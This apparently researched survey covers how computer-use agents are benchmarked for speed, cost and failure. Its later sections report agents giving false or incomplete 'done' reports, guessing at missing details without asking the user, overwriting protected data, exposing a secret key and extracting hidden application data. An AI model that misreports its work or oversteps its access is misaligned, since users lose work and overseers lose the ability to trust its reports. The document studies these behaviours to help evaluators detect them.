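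**Batched actions.** Sending several actions in one reply saves model calls and time. When the *cua-speedrun* researchers limited GPT-6 Astra to one action per reply, its score stayed the same but its average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds. Abhyankar and colleagues had estimated how much batching was possible by grouping actions a person could perform from the same view of the screen. Spreadsheet tasks averaged 13.2 actions but only 4.5 groups. In Chrome, where clicks often change the page, tasks averaged 5.8 actions and 4.3 groups, so batching helps a browser agent less.

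### The Weighted Efficiency Score

Counting steps doesn't reward success, since an agent can take very few steps by giving up. Abhyankar and colleagues proposed the Weighted Efficiency Score (WES) to combine the two. Two graduate students first worked out the fewest steps that a person would need for each of OSWorld's 369 tasks, and tested their solutions on the benchmark's virtual machine. The calculation begins with the successful runs:

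WES⁺ = (1 ÷ *n*) × the sum of (human steps ÷ agent steps) over all successes

Here *n* is the total number of tasks, so a failed task adds nothing. The second part is a penalty for the steps that the agent wastes on failures:

WES = WES⁺ × (1 − average steps in a failed run ÷ step budget)

For example, suppose an agent attempts four tasks. It succeeds at two, taking twice as many steps as a person on one (an efficiency of 0.5) and four times as many on the other (0.25). It gives up on the other two after an average of 30 steps. WES⁺ is 0.75 ÷ 4, or 0.1875. With a budget of 50 steps, the penalty multiplies this by 0.4, giving a final score of 0.075. With a budget of 100 steps, the penalty multiplies it by 0.7, giving 0.131.

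The agent did the same things in both cases, but its score rose by 75% because the tester declared a larger budget, which the agent never used. Abhyankar and colleagues think it fairest to use each agent's own budget, because an agent with a higher limit may take more steps. That is reasonable for runs that reach the limit, but it rewards a larger budget when the agent stops by itself.

A worse flaw is that the penalty depends on the length of failed runs but not on their number. An agent that completes 99 of 100 tasks as efficiently as a person and reaches the step limit on the last one gets a WES of zero. But an agent that quickly makes a false claim of success incurs almost no penalty.

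The study's best-known finding, that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary, is also based on this score. The best agent had a success rate of 41.4%, a WES of 15.6%, and a WES of 9.6% when each group of actions counted as one human step. Dividing the success rate by those two scores gives 2.7 and 4.3. These ratios therefore combine extra steps in successful runs with the penalty for failures. In the four-task example, the same division gives 6.7 with the 50-step budget, although neither successful run took more than four times the necessary steps. A developer would learn more from seeing the ratio of agent steps to human steps in successful runs and the average length of failed runs separately.

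### Elapsed time against human experts

Steps are only a rough substitute for time, because one step may take a second or a minute. *OSExpert* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) timed agents and people on 113 tasks in office, image-editing and data-visualisation software. The people, experts who had practised the tasks beforehand, averaged 11 to 48 seconds depending on the group of tasks, while the existing agents averaged 83 to 1,260.

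Liu and colleagues summarise the agents as roughly 5 to 50 times slower than experts. Their table shows a wider range, from about 3 times slower for the fastest agent on one group of tasks to about 70 times for the slowest on another. None of these agents completed more than 10% of the tasks in any group, so their times come mostly from failed runs, whereas the expert times are for completed tasks. The harness stopped failed runs after 30 steps.

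The OSExpert agent was much faster, averaging 27 to 44 seconds, and completed 25% to 37% of the tasks in each group. Before the test, it explored each program and recorded which functions it could and couldn't operate. If a request needed a function it had failed to learn, it stopped early and reported an error. Most of the time saved came from these early stops. Without this check, the averages rose to between 61 and 91 seconds, while removing the agent's other time-saving feature, a small model that plans the whole task at once, made much less difference.

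An agent that admits failure after seconds instead of minutes can save the user time, but a single average then can't show whether an agent works quickly or just gives up early. The time per completed task, calculated as for Agent-E, is more informative. On the long LibreOffice tasks, CoAct-1 averaged 1,104 seconds per task and completed 8% of them, or almost four hours per completed task. OSExpert averaged 29 seconds and completed 29%, or about 100 seconds per completed task, excluding the time it had spent exploring the software.

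## Live-website experiments: how long successful and failed runs take

Agent-E's failed runs took longer than its successful ones (220 seconds versus 150), and the small models that Wei and colleagues tested also took more steps when they failed. A larger test on live websites found this pattern in only half of its models, so a developer can't assume that a time limit slightly above the length of a normal success would lose few completed tasks.

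*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks across 144 live websites. Unlike most WebVoyager tasks, these require the agent to submit something, such as an order, a booking or a job application. Newer models have since replaced all eight, so the success rates are a poor guide to current agents. The run times and stop reasons are still useful because they show how differently agents can fail.

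### How the test worked

The test had to use real websites without placing real orders. For each task, a person first did the work in the same browser and identified the network request that would complete it. When an agent sent a matching request, the harness recorded its contents and blocked it. Everything before that point, including logins, searches and filling a cart, happened on the real site. The agent had an invented user's details, a working email address and a fake credit card, and was told to proceed without asking for confirmation.

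All eight models used the same harness, OpenClaw, and tried each task once. The harness did not limit steps, but it stopped a run after 30 minutes or after five minutes without any action.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every run by comparing it with the person's run. A human reviewer also judged two of the models' runs, and the verdicts matched for 93.5% of Sonnet 4.6's own runs and 85.0% of GPT-5.4's. The second figure is much worse than it looks, because the judge and the reviewer disagreed about which runs succeeded. The judge passed 10 GPT-5.4 runs, the reviewer passed 13, and they disagreed about 23. Unless one of the published percentages is wrong, they agreed on no GPT-5.4 successes, compared with 47 for Sonnet 4.6.

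A run could also pass without the harness intercepting a final request. The harness intercepted a final request in 111 of the 1,224 runs, but the judge passed 215. The judge's rules allowed this in some cases, such as when a site demanded phone verification and the agent had done everything correctly up to then.

### Successful and failed runs compared

The last column of this table is calculated from the published costs and success rates.

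| Model | Success rate | Successful run | Failed run | Failed at the 30-minute limit | Cost per task | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 698 s | 540 s | 17.0% | $7.51 | $22.53 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | 669 s | 620 s | 5.2% | $1.02 | $3.90 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 1,089 s | 1,829 s | 48.4% | $0.64 | $2.65 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | 605 s | 764 s | 10.5% | $1.55 | $8.18 |
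| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 594 s | 577 s | 2.0% | $1.68 | $9.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | 646 s | 1,066 s | 35.3% | $3.34 | $34.07 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 437 s | 188 s | 3.9% | $1.91 | $29.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | 313 s | 460 s | 7.2% | $0.11 | $3.37 |

The times appear to be medians. About a third of GLM-5's failed runs ended before the 30-minute limit, but its figure for failed runs is just over that limit, so it can't be a mean. People who did the tasks took a median of 266 seconds.

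Failed runs took longer than successful ones for GLM-5 and the three Gemini models, but were shorter for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and slightly shorter for Qwen 3.5 and Haiku 4.5. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers a different collection of agent tasks, also found no consistent pattern. In its results, GPT-5.4 ran for a similar time whether it succeeded or failed, while GPT-5-Nano, the weakest model, ran longest on its failures.

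The way runs ended explains much of the variation. GPT-5.4 ended 85 of its 153 runs itself. Its median run had four tool calls and sent no requests to any website, so it often stopped before opening a page. GLM-5 tended to run until the harness stopped it. The time limit ended 69 of its runs according to the recorded stop reasons, or about 74 according to the percentage in the timing table.

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite went idle in 131 runs, and the harness waited five minutes before stopping each one. Its median failed run of 460 seconds therefore probably contained only about 160 seconds of activity, less than its median successful run. With a one-minute idle limit, its failures would have looked shorter than its successes, although it had only five successes.

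Three attempts to create a meeting poll on Doodle, a scheduling site, show how much a run depends on the agent's behaviour. Qwen 3.5 finished the task in about four and a half minutes. GPT-5.4 spent about five minutes trying to control the calendar with its own scripts, then gave up and offered to use another site. Gemini 3 Flash ran for 25 minutes, and 125 of its 163 turns repeated a command that the harness had already rejected as invalid.

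### Why Sonnet's failures had more tool calls but took less time

Zhang and colleagues also report that Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 64 tool calls in successful runs and 120 in failed ones. In the timing table, its failed runs are shorter than its successful ones, but that table includes all 153 runs, while the tool-call comparison leaves out runs that never really started.

The published median across all of Sonnet's runs was 61 tool calls, so at least 77 runs had 61 or fewer. At most 25 of its 51 successes were that short, because the median success had 64 calls, so at least 52 of its 102 failures had 61 or fewer. Sonnet's failures seem to have included many short runs as well as long ones, and 26 failures reached the time limit. A reader who saw only the 120 calls would expect failures to be slow, but the 540 seconds alone would lead them to expect quick ones.

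### What went wrong in Sonnet's failed runs

Zhang and colleagues read 26 of Sonnet's failed runs and sorted them by cause, sometimes giving a run more than one.

| Cause | Runs |
|---|---|
| Website blocked automated visitors | 8 |
| Agent stopped just before the final submission | 7 |
| Agent got stuck at login or sign-up | 5 |
| Agent chose the wrong version of a product | 4 |
| Agent repeated actions without making progress | 3 |
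| Agent invented details for a form | 2 |

One run on Soko Glam, a skincare shop, stopped just before submission. Sonnet found a cleanser and a serum, put both in the cart and started filling in the delivery form. The record ends after 173 seconds, partway through the street address. The harness had already intercepted a request that matched the expected one, but the request's address and phone fields were empty. A test that checked only for a matching request would have counted the run as a success.

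On DoorDash, Sonnet had to order a Big Mac and a 20-piece box of McNuggets. It filled the cart, wrote that both items were correct and went to the checkout. The final request lacked the cart's identification number, so it would not have placed an order. The run took 768 seconds. Zhang and colleagues call this a false completion, but the published extract has no closing message telling the user that the order was placed. The extract shows a wrong assessment of progress more clearly than an oblivious failure.

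In the DoorDash run, the instruction asked for one 20-piece box, and Sonnet chose one. The judge objected that it had not chosen two boxes of ten, and the table of causes lists the run as a wrong product. The judge seems to have penalised Sonnet for differing from the person's order, although the faulty submission would have failed the run anyway.

Agents can also reach the final step and submit the wrong thing. ClawBench's public leaderboard, *Web Agent Benchmark*, lists an agent that sent a matching final request in 48.5% of runs on a later set of 130 tasks. A model judge accepted the contents in only 18.5% of runs. Outside a test, the 39 requests the judge did not accept could have become incorrect orders or applications. The leaderboard's column for total running time is blank for this agent.

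### What a completed task cost

GLM-5 had the lowest cost per completed task, at $2.65. Sonnet 4.6 cost almost 12 times as much per attempt and 8.5 times as much per completed task. Over the whole test, Sonnet completed 14 more tasks and cost $1,051 more, or about $75 for each extra task. That might be worth paying for a job application, but probably not for ordering a takeaway meal.

GPT-5.4 cost a fairly low $1.91 per task but $29.22 per completed task, because the cost of its 143 failures is spread over few successes. The cost per completed task also depends heavily on the grading. Using the human reviewer's 13 passes instead of the judge's 10 lowers it to $22.48, while the same change lowers Sonnet's only from $22.53 to $21.68, so the apparent difference between the two models mostly disappears.

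Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, at $3.37, was cheaper by this measure than every other model except GLM-5. But it failed about 30 times for every success, which would make it useless to most people.

These costs cover only model usage. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* recommends also including the cost of tools, the computer running the agent and checking the results, and publishing the prices used. If a person has to check every run, checking could easily be the largest cost for a cheap model that fails often.

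The website also affects the cost. *AX is the New AEO* (2026) compared sites that were ready for AI agents with sites that weren't, using four agent systems. On the unprepared sites, three systems cost 6% to 36% more per run, and the fourth cost 7% less because a blocked page gives the model less to read. But only 56% of runs on unprepared sites produced an answer based on the business's own site, compared with 78% on prepared sites, and each such answer cost 64% more on average across the four systems.

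### Means and medians on WebArena

The clearest evidence that failed runs take longer than successful ones comes from websites that testers host themselves. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), by the company Shanghai Qiji Zhifeng, gives the number of decisions its agents made on the 812 tasks of WebArena-Verified, a corrected version of WebArena. A decision is one reply from the model, which may contain several actions. The last column is calculated from the report's figures.

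| Agent | Successes: mean | Successes: median | Failures: mean | Failures: median | Decisions spent on failures | Decisions per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorthCUA-Nano | 13.4 | 9 | 33.9 | 19 | 58.5% | 32 |
| NorthCUA-Mini | 13.6 | 10 | 29.6 | 18 | 50.6% | 28 |
| NorthCUA-Pro | 15.0 | 10 | 26.5 | 15.5 | 38.4% | 24 |

The mean is well above the median in every case because a few runs were very long. For Nano, failures were 2.5 times as long as successes by the mean and 2.1 times by the median. The median better shows what a user will usually experience, but the mean is better for budgeting because multiplying it by the number of runs gives the total. The formula for expected time to a correct result also uses the mean, so the medians from ClawBench can't go into it.

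Pro needed a quarter fewer decisions per completed task than Nano, because it failed less often and its failed runs were shorter. The successful runs alone don't show this advantage, since Pro's median there is one decision higher than Nano's. Part of the difference may come from training, since Pro's figures reflect a final stage of reinforcement learning that Nano's and Mini's don't.

Even in these experiments, the length of a run is a weak sign of whether it will fail. At least a quarter of Pro's failures ended within 10 decisions, the median length of its successful runs. Pro also completed 24 tasks that took 50 decisions or more, including one that took 93. A limit of 49 decisions would have stopped all 24, which made up 4% of its successes.

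Failed runs can look slow because difficult tasks take longer and fail more often, even if failing adds no time. Mini made a median of 10 decisions on single-site tasks and 27.5 on multi-site tasks, where it succeeded much less often. Its successful runs were also longer on the multi-site tasks. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) separated the effect of task difficulty from that of failure for 19 coding agents. Every agent's failed runs were longer overall, but on 263 of 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, the successful agents took more steps on average. Agents may sometimes fail because they stop too early.

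### What a time limit hides

GLM-5's failed runs lasted a median of 1,829 seconds because the harness stopped most of them at its 30-minute limit. Nobody knows how long those runs would have taken or whether some would have succeeded. Statisticians call observations cut off this way right-censored. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) applies the idea to agents. If *T* is the time a run needs to succeed and the harness stops it at time *C*, the tester learns only that *T* is greater than *C*.

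Suppose an agent would complete five tasks after 5, 10, 20, 40 and 60 minutes if nobody stopped it. This table shows what a tester would record under different time limits.

| Time limit | Tasks completed | Average successful run | Average failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 27 minutes | – |
| 30 minutes | 3 of 5 | 11.7 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 2 of 5 | 7.5 minutes | 15 minutes |

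Shortening the limit improves both averages, even though the agent is no faster and completes fewer tasks. Excluding the runs that reached the limit doesn't correct this, because the remaining successes are the quick ones.

Step limits have the same effect. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), an agent using Kimi 3.1 Pro had gathered the details for a sales order and filled it in when it reached its 50-step limit. The final screenshot showed the order marked "Not Saved". Limits matter more as tasks get longer. On Odysseys, a benchmark of long web tasks, *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) reports a median of 162 minutes per task, which fell to 110 when several agents worked in parallel. A 30-minute limit would have cut off more than half of those runs.

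An agent that gives up after three minutes differs from one that times out, because a later deadline would not have changed its run. This difference affects which statistical method is suitable. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses Kaplan–Meier curves, a standard method for censored data, to study when agents end an episode. The method assumes that a censored run would have continued much like the runs still under observation. That assumption is questionable for a timeout, since the hardest tasks may run longest, and wrong for an agent that has quit. If a tester treated GPT-5.4's early exits as censored, the curve would overestimate its success rate.

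### Completion curves

A simpler solution is to plot the share of tasks completed by each point in time:

Completion by time *t* = runs that succeeded within *t* ÷ all runs

Early exits and timeouts stay in the denominator, so an agent can't improve its curve by failing quickly. In the five-task example, the curve is at two out of five at 15 minutes whether the time limit was 15 minutes, 30 minutes or unlimited. A shorter limit ends the curve sooner, and the curve's final value is the success rate.

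*Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) presents such curves for two general-purpose agent systems, OpenClaw and NanoBot, both using OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Each system attempted the same 23 tasks once.

| Time allowed | OpenClaw: completed | NanoBot: completed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 | 3 |
| 30 seconds | 5 | 5 |
| 60 seconds | 5 | 6 |
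| No cut-off | 6 | 6 |

The curves show a much smaller advantage for NanoBot than the median run times do (10 seconds, against 34 for OpenClaw), because most of the runs failed. NanoBot did at least as well as OpenClaw on 18 of the 23 tasks while using no more time or memory, but on ten of those 18 both systems failed and NanoBot only used less time or memory. The sample is small, and the runs were graded by one person who knew which system was which.

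Rankings can also change with the time allowed. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a benchmark of scientific programming tasks, OpenAI's Astra had solved 49.6% of the tasks after ten minutes and Anthropic's Fable 25.9%. Fable overtook Astra at about 31 minutes and had solved 67.1% after an hour, compared with Astra's 63.1%. A user waiting at the screen would prefer Astra, but one who leaves the work running over lunch might prefer Fable.

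ClawBench's figures allow a rough estimate of the share of tasks completed by a given time, since half of a model's successes arrive by its median success time. Sonnet 4.6 had completed about 17% of the tasks after 12 minutes and 33% after 30 minutes. Qwen 3.5 had completed about 13% after 11 minutes, while GLM-5 took 18 minutes to reach 12%. The people had completed half of the tasks in under four and a half minutes.

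Each curve could have risen further only by the share of runs that timed out. If every GLM-5 run that failed at the limit had eventually succeeded, its success rate would have been about 73%. The same calculation gives only 20% for Haiku 4.5, so a longer limit could hardly have helped it. Most computer-use agents on shorter tasks may also have little to gain from a longer limit. In *CURA* (2026), an agent solved 77.0% of 361 desktop tasks within 50 steps. The next 50 steps added only 3.3 percentage points, and only 6 of the 70 failures reached the limit.

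Drawing these curves from existing runs is complicated because an agent may do the work without finishing the run. *Harness or Model?* (2026) found that, of 81 coding runs stopped at a 20-minute limit, 22 had already produced a correct result. The tester has to decide whether such runs count, and may not know when the result became correct. *CheckerBench* (2026) counts a run only if the agent has finished by the cut-off.

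A deadline can also change how an agent works. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped sooner when its instructions gave a four-hour limit, often after about one hour on an aircraft-design task. No run reached the limit, so the shorter deadline affected the agent only through what it had been told. A curve from runs with an eight-hour limit would therefore not reliably predict its results with a four-hour limit. A developer who plans to give users a ten-minute limit should test the agent with the same limit, stated to it in the same way.

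## Reviews of failures: what goes wrong and whether the agent says so

Someone has to read a failed run to learn what went wrong and what the agent told the user, because run times and stop reasons show only how long the run lasted and what ended it. Zhang and colleagues read 26 of Sonnet 4.6's failures on ClawBench, but their list of causes mixes reasons for failing, such as a website that blocks automated visitors, with descriptions of where the run ended, such as stopping just before the final submission.

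### Four ways to classify a failure

A developer can learn more by recording four things about each failed run separately.

| What to record | Examples | Where to find it | Decision it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Misread number, wrong click, forgotten requirement, website block | Screenshots and actions | What to fix |
| Stop reason | Agent finished, step limit, refusal, crash | Harness log | Where to set limits and when to retry |
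| Report to the user | Admitted failure, false "done", no message | Final message, compared with the outcome | How much of the work people need to check |
| Consequence | Nothing changed, work half done, wrong thing done, irreversible harm | Files, accounts and orders after the run | Which tasks to allow and when to require approval |

Suppose a manager asks an agent to order the chairs listed in a scanned request, and the agent reads 60 as 80. It places the order and reports that the chairs are on their way. The cause is a misread number, the stop reason is an ordinary finish, and the report is a false "done". The consequence is an order for 20 unwanted chairs, which the shop may not agree to cancel. If the shop had rejected the company's card, the same misreading would have done no harm. If the harness had reached its time limit just after the order, the manager would have received no report.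 A tester therefore can't work out any of the four labels from the other three.

The cause of a failure is usually the hardest thing to establish, because a long run can contain several mistakes and only some of them matter. *OSWorld 2.0* tagged each task with the difficulties it contained, such as conflicting instructions or a page that keeps changing, and then reviewed runs by three models. It labeled a difficulty "handled" if the agent dealt with it, "blocked" if the agent failed because of it, and "untested" if the agent never reached it, found a way around it or failed for another reason. Without the "untested" label, a developer might spend months improving a skill that the runs had not tested.

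### Office work: few errors, mostly unreported

By late 2026, the best agents made very few mistakes on short office tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes a test of 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agent received a short brief and some files in a real OneDrive folder, and worked from screenshots alone. Most tasks allowed 120 turns, and each had a two-hour limit. A script checked the saved files item by item and gave partial credit.

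GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98% at their highest reasoning effort. This is an average partial score, so an agent could reach it by making a small mistake in every task or larger mistakes in a few. Opus scored 100% on 50 tasks and lost points only on the other two, both of which involved following a drawn line. To average 98%, it must have earned only about half of the points on those two. Its success rate was therefore about 96%, or slightly higher if some of its attempts at those two tasks were perfect.

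The company also examined why seven of the models lost points. Misreading the screen accounted for 48% to 100% of each model's losses. Five models, including Terra and Opus, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. That is a big change from GTA1, the 2025 agent that got stuck clicking the wrong part of Chrome's settings page.

Models also misread images in much simpler tests. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Visual questions accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on them than on text questions. A developer therefore can't count on a higher effort setting to remove this type of error.

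The agents' reports to the user were much less impressive than their scores. The prompt asked them to finish once they believed the work was complete. In 349 (87%) of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. The 400 include every finished attempt that lost any points, so one wrong cell counts the same as a badly damaged document.

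Artificial Analysis concludes that retries don't help much because models tend to repeat their mistakes. For four models, including Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items the model got wrong in every attempt. A user who ran such a task twice could get the same wrong number both times and take it as confirmation. The other 46% to 71% of losses were on items the model got right at least once. Comparing two runs could expose some of these errors, but someone would still have to work out which run was correct.

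Terra cost $0.17 per attempt and Opus $2.90, about 17 times as much for the same score. When the company replaced the browser with tools for running code on the files, the costs fell to $0.087 and $0.94. The top models also scored two to three points higher this way, probably because code can read a cell's value directly. The published times are 1.9 minutes per task for Terra and 7.8 for Opus, but the company calculated them by dividing output tokens by the model's output speed. They leave out page loading and the time spent processing screenshots, so a user would wait longer.

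### Whether unreported errors still matter at 98%

Failure reports may matter less when an agent rarely fails, because a user can rely more on such an agent than on one that fails often and admits half of its failures. Agent-E failed to notice about half of its failures, a smaller share than the 87% in the office test, yet about 15% of its "done" reports were false. If Opus had reported all its failures as done, only about 4% of its "done" reports would have been false.

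The opposite argument is that the few remaining errors are the ones users are least likely to notice. A spreadsheet with one misread figure looks finished, whereas an agent that can't click the right button often leaves an obvious gap. At an error rate of 4%, a batch of 25 spreadsheets contains one mistake on average, and someone checking them may well stop looking carefully before reaching it.

The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* supports this concern with results from 91 harder tasks. Weaker models overlooked relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that emerge only from combining several sources. The leading model fully solved just 3% of the tasks, so its users would have had to check many polished but incomplete results.

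The two arguments are compatible, because the value of checking depends on both the error rate and the cost of a mistake. If a check catches every error, it is worthwhile when

Share of "done" reports that are wrong × cost of an unnoticed error > cost of a check

If a check takes $2 of someone's time, Agent-E's work was worth checking whenever a mistake would cost more than about $13. With Opus, the threshold on tasks like these would be about $50, which would justify skipping the check for an internal seating plan but not for a payroll file.

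Knowing why an agent fails can partly make up for its not reporting failures. A developer who knew that Opus lost points only when following drawn lines could send those tasks to a person and leave most of the others unchecked. This would be much harder if the errors were spread evenly across the 52 tasks.

### Long workflows: forgotten requirements and missing checks

Agents made many more mistakes, and different ones, on longer work. *OSWorld 2.0*, released in June 2026, has 108 workflows that combine desktop programs with 31 self-hosted websites, including an email service, a bank and a team chat. In one, the agent must file a travel expense claim using a policy document, receipts in an inbox, bank records and an earlier claim. An email that changes the task may arrive while the agent is working. In some tasks, the agent can also question a simulated user who knows a limited set of facts.

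Workflows have about 27 checkpoints on average. The partial score reflects how much of the work meets them, while binary completion requires a fully correct result. The table shows launch results with a limit of 500 steps, and newer models have since surpassed those results. The last column is calculated from the published costs and completion rates.

| Model at launch | Binary completion | Partial score | Cost per task | Cost per completed task |
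|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 | $351 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 | $185 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 | $196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 | $269 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 | $52 |

The best agent met more than half of the requirements but finished only a fifth of the tasks. Opus 4.8 cost $38.80 more per task than Opus 4.7 and completed 2.4 percentage points more of the tasks, or about $1,600 for each additional completed task. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Opus 4.7 but completed fewer tasks, so a buyer who saw only the partial scores would have wrongly expected GPT-5.5 to finish more.

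The researchers read runs by all the models and found that the agents could usually operate the programs. They more often failed because they lost track of what the task required. Some forgot file formats or naming rules in the instruction, and others missed a message that changed the rules partway through. When information was missing, agents tended to guess. In one task, weaker agents submitted an application for a DS-2019, a certificate exchange visitors to the United States need, without asking the user for the missing financial evidence.

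The review also measured how agents spent their effort by labelling the activity in every block of five steps. Recovering from errors and repairing them took up less than 7% of the effort for every model. The paper's introduction describes this as effort spent on "detecting and repairing" errors, but its breakdown lists verification separately, at another 9.8%. The agents therefore did some checking but did less to fix what they found, and the researchers describe cases in which an agent noticed a problem and carried on with its original plan.

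Repair was a small share of these agents' work, even though they left about 80% to 97% of the tasks unfinished and so had plenty to repair. A small share isn't a fault in itself, since an agent that makes few mistakes has little to repair. Raising the step limit alone did not help GPT-5.5, whose completion rate was about the same at 150, 300 and 500 steps.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* reviewed failed runs from five tests of web and desktop agents and found that poor planning and poor checking caused more of the genuine failures than wrong clicks or misidentified buttons. In the office test, misreading was the main cause. The results probably differ because a short office brief states what to do, while the requirements of a long workflow are scattered across messages, files and websites. Developers therefore can't assume that the causes of failure in one set of tasks will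 apply to another.

Two agents can fail the same task for different reasons. In a purchase-order workflow, GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying code and overwrote a protected row, destroying information that somebody might need. Opus 4.7 missed one approved purchase, so it also failed, but it left the existing data intact and a person could add the missing purchase.

### What agents leave out of their reports

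A report can mislead by omission. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents had to review a set of files and left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. The paper classed between 59% and 96% of these incomplete runs as misleading, depending on the model. Some agents claimed to have reviewed everything, and others did not mention the gap. A tester who looks only for false claims will miss the second group.

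When agents make false claims, they often report a finished step as a finished task. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 235 of the unfaithful claims it examined (about 69%) overstated what the work achieved. The largest group, 110 claims, described incomplete work as complete. One agent passed 225 software tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done", but it had uploaded them to the wrong place, so the person who requested them didn't receive them.

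*Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) describes browser agents that fill in a form or click a preliminary button and declare success, although the site's database shows an empty cart or no booking. The standard model judge for live WebVoyager tasks can record such a failure as a success, because it receives only the final screenshot and is instructed to accept unsupported claims in the agent's answer.

Agents' admissions of failure appear to be much more reliable than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which tested coding agents, reviewers found nine final reports that the record did not support, and in all nine the agent claimed to have finished. Agents admitted failure or partial completion in 21 reports, and none of those was wrong. With only 21 cases, the true error rate for admissions could still be as high as about 13%, and browser agents may behave differently. If the pattern holds for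 browser agents, a harness could safely act on an agent's admission, for example by passing the task to a person, but it would still need to check a "done" report independently.

The agent's context can also change its report even when the work is the same. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) tested nine model deployments and altered the context in several ways at once, including who was responsible for the task. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% of responses. Some models may have taken "completed" to mean that they had nothing left to do, even if the user's task was unfinished. A developer can reduce this ambiguity by asking the agent to state what it changed, what it checked and what remains. It also makes sense to test reports with the instructions that the released product will use.

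In a small experiment with browser agents, the number of failures that the agent didn't report varied widely across combinations of task and model. Two openly available models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, attempted each of four short tasks 20 times. On a task that required deleting items until one was left, Mistral Small failed without reporting it in 12 runs and gpt-oss-120b in two. On a counting task, Mistral Small did so in 18 runs and gpt-oss-120b in all 20. Neither model had any unreported failures when logging in to a website.

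Neither model admitted a failure in any of these 160 runs. But when the experimenter ended the login session partway through, Mistral Small reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs. A login page that reappears is much easier to notice than a count that is off by one. The same difference may explain why Agent-E usually admitted failure on Google Flights but rarely on Booking. There is too little data to rank the models, since one experimenter tested four tasks with 20 runs for each combination.

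### What a failed run leaves behind

A failed run may change nothing, or it may leave the user with work to undo. In the behaviour analysis for *OSWorld 2.0*, each model earned some credit without completing the task in between 50.0% and 67.6% of its runs. GPT-5.5 scored zero in 19% of its runs, compared with 45% for MiniMax M3. GPT-5.5's lower rate is probably better when the task is drafting a document, because someone can finish the draft. But a half-completed application or bank transfer may be worse than an untouched one if the user has to find out which parts went through before trying again.

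Runs that achieve their goal can also do damage. Some of the tasks included checks for side effects. One agent uploaded a software project to GitLab but exposed a secret access key in one of its files. Testers who record consequences only for failed runs would miss the exposed key. Another agent saw that the computer had about 398 MB of free space, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, and filled the disk. Across 216 runs, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks and extracted hidden data from applications in about 14%. Bypassing the interface can skip a warning that the user would have wanted to see, though it isn't always harmful.

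OpenAI advises developers to have agents ask for approval before committing to anything, as a safeguard against irreversible mistakes. Decodo, which sells proxy and web-scraping services, looked for this safeguard, among other features, when it compared 45 browsing tools. The full headline of TechRadar's article on the study, *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks*, adds "despite claiming they can". This refers to vendors' claims about their products, though it could be misread as saying that the agents falsely reported finishing their work. The study doesn't provide a rate of oblivious failures.

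*AI agents fail to ace browsing tasks in Decodo test* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes how Decodo scored 45 tools on how clearly their vendors documented ten functions, then tested selected claims in practice. Purchases had the lowest average score, 0.43 out of 2, because agents often got through part of the process but not the final step. Only ten of the 45 tools had a documented confirmation step before irreversible actions. Seven of the 17 tools that could run without the user present had no documented step.

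These figures mainly describe documentation, so a tool may ask for confirmation even if its vendor doesn't mention it. A buyer can check this by giving the agent a test account and a purchase to make, then seeing whether it stops before paying. The approval request also needs to show the details. In the chair example, a manager would probably approve a request that showed only "Place the order?", but might catch the misread number if it also showed "80 chairs".

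## Repeated runs and audits of grading: how far one success figure can be trusted

An agent that stops before paying in one test purchase may pay without asking in the next, so a buyer who runs one test learns only what the agent did once. Most published success rates have the same weakness, because testers usually run each task once. The rates also include any grading mistakes.

### Running the same tasks ten times

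Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran Agent S3, a later version of Agent S2, with GPT-5 ten times on the same OSWorld tasks. The agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time, so it solved about 42% in some runs and failed them in others.

Researchers call the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds pass@k, and the chance that all *k* succeed pass^k. To estimate them, a tester runs each task *n* times and counts the successes, *c*. With C(*a*, *b*) as the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, the estimates are

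pass^k = the average over tasks of C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

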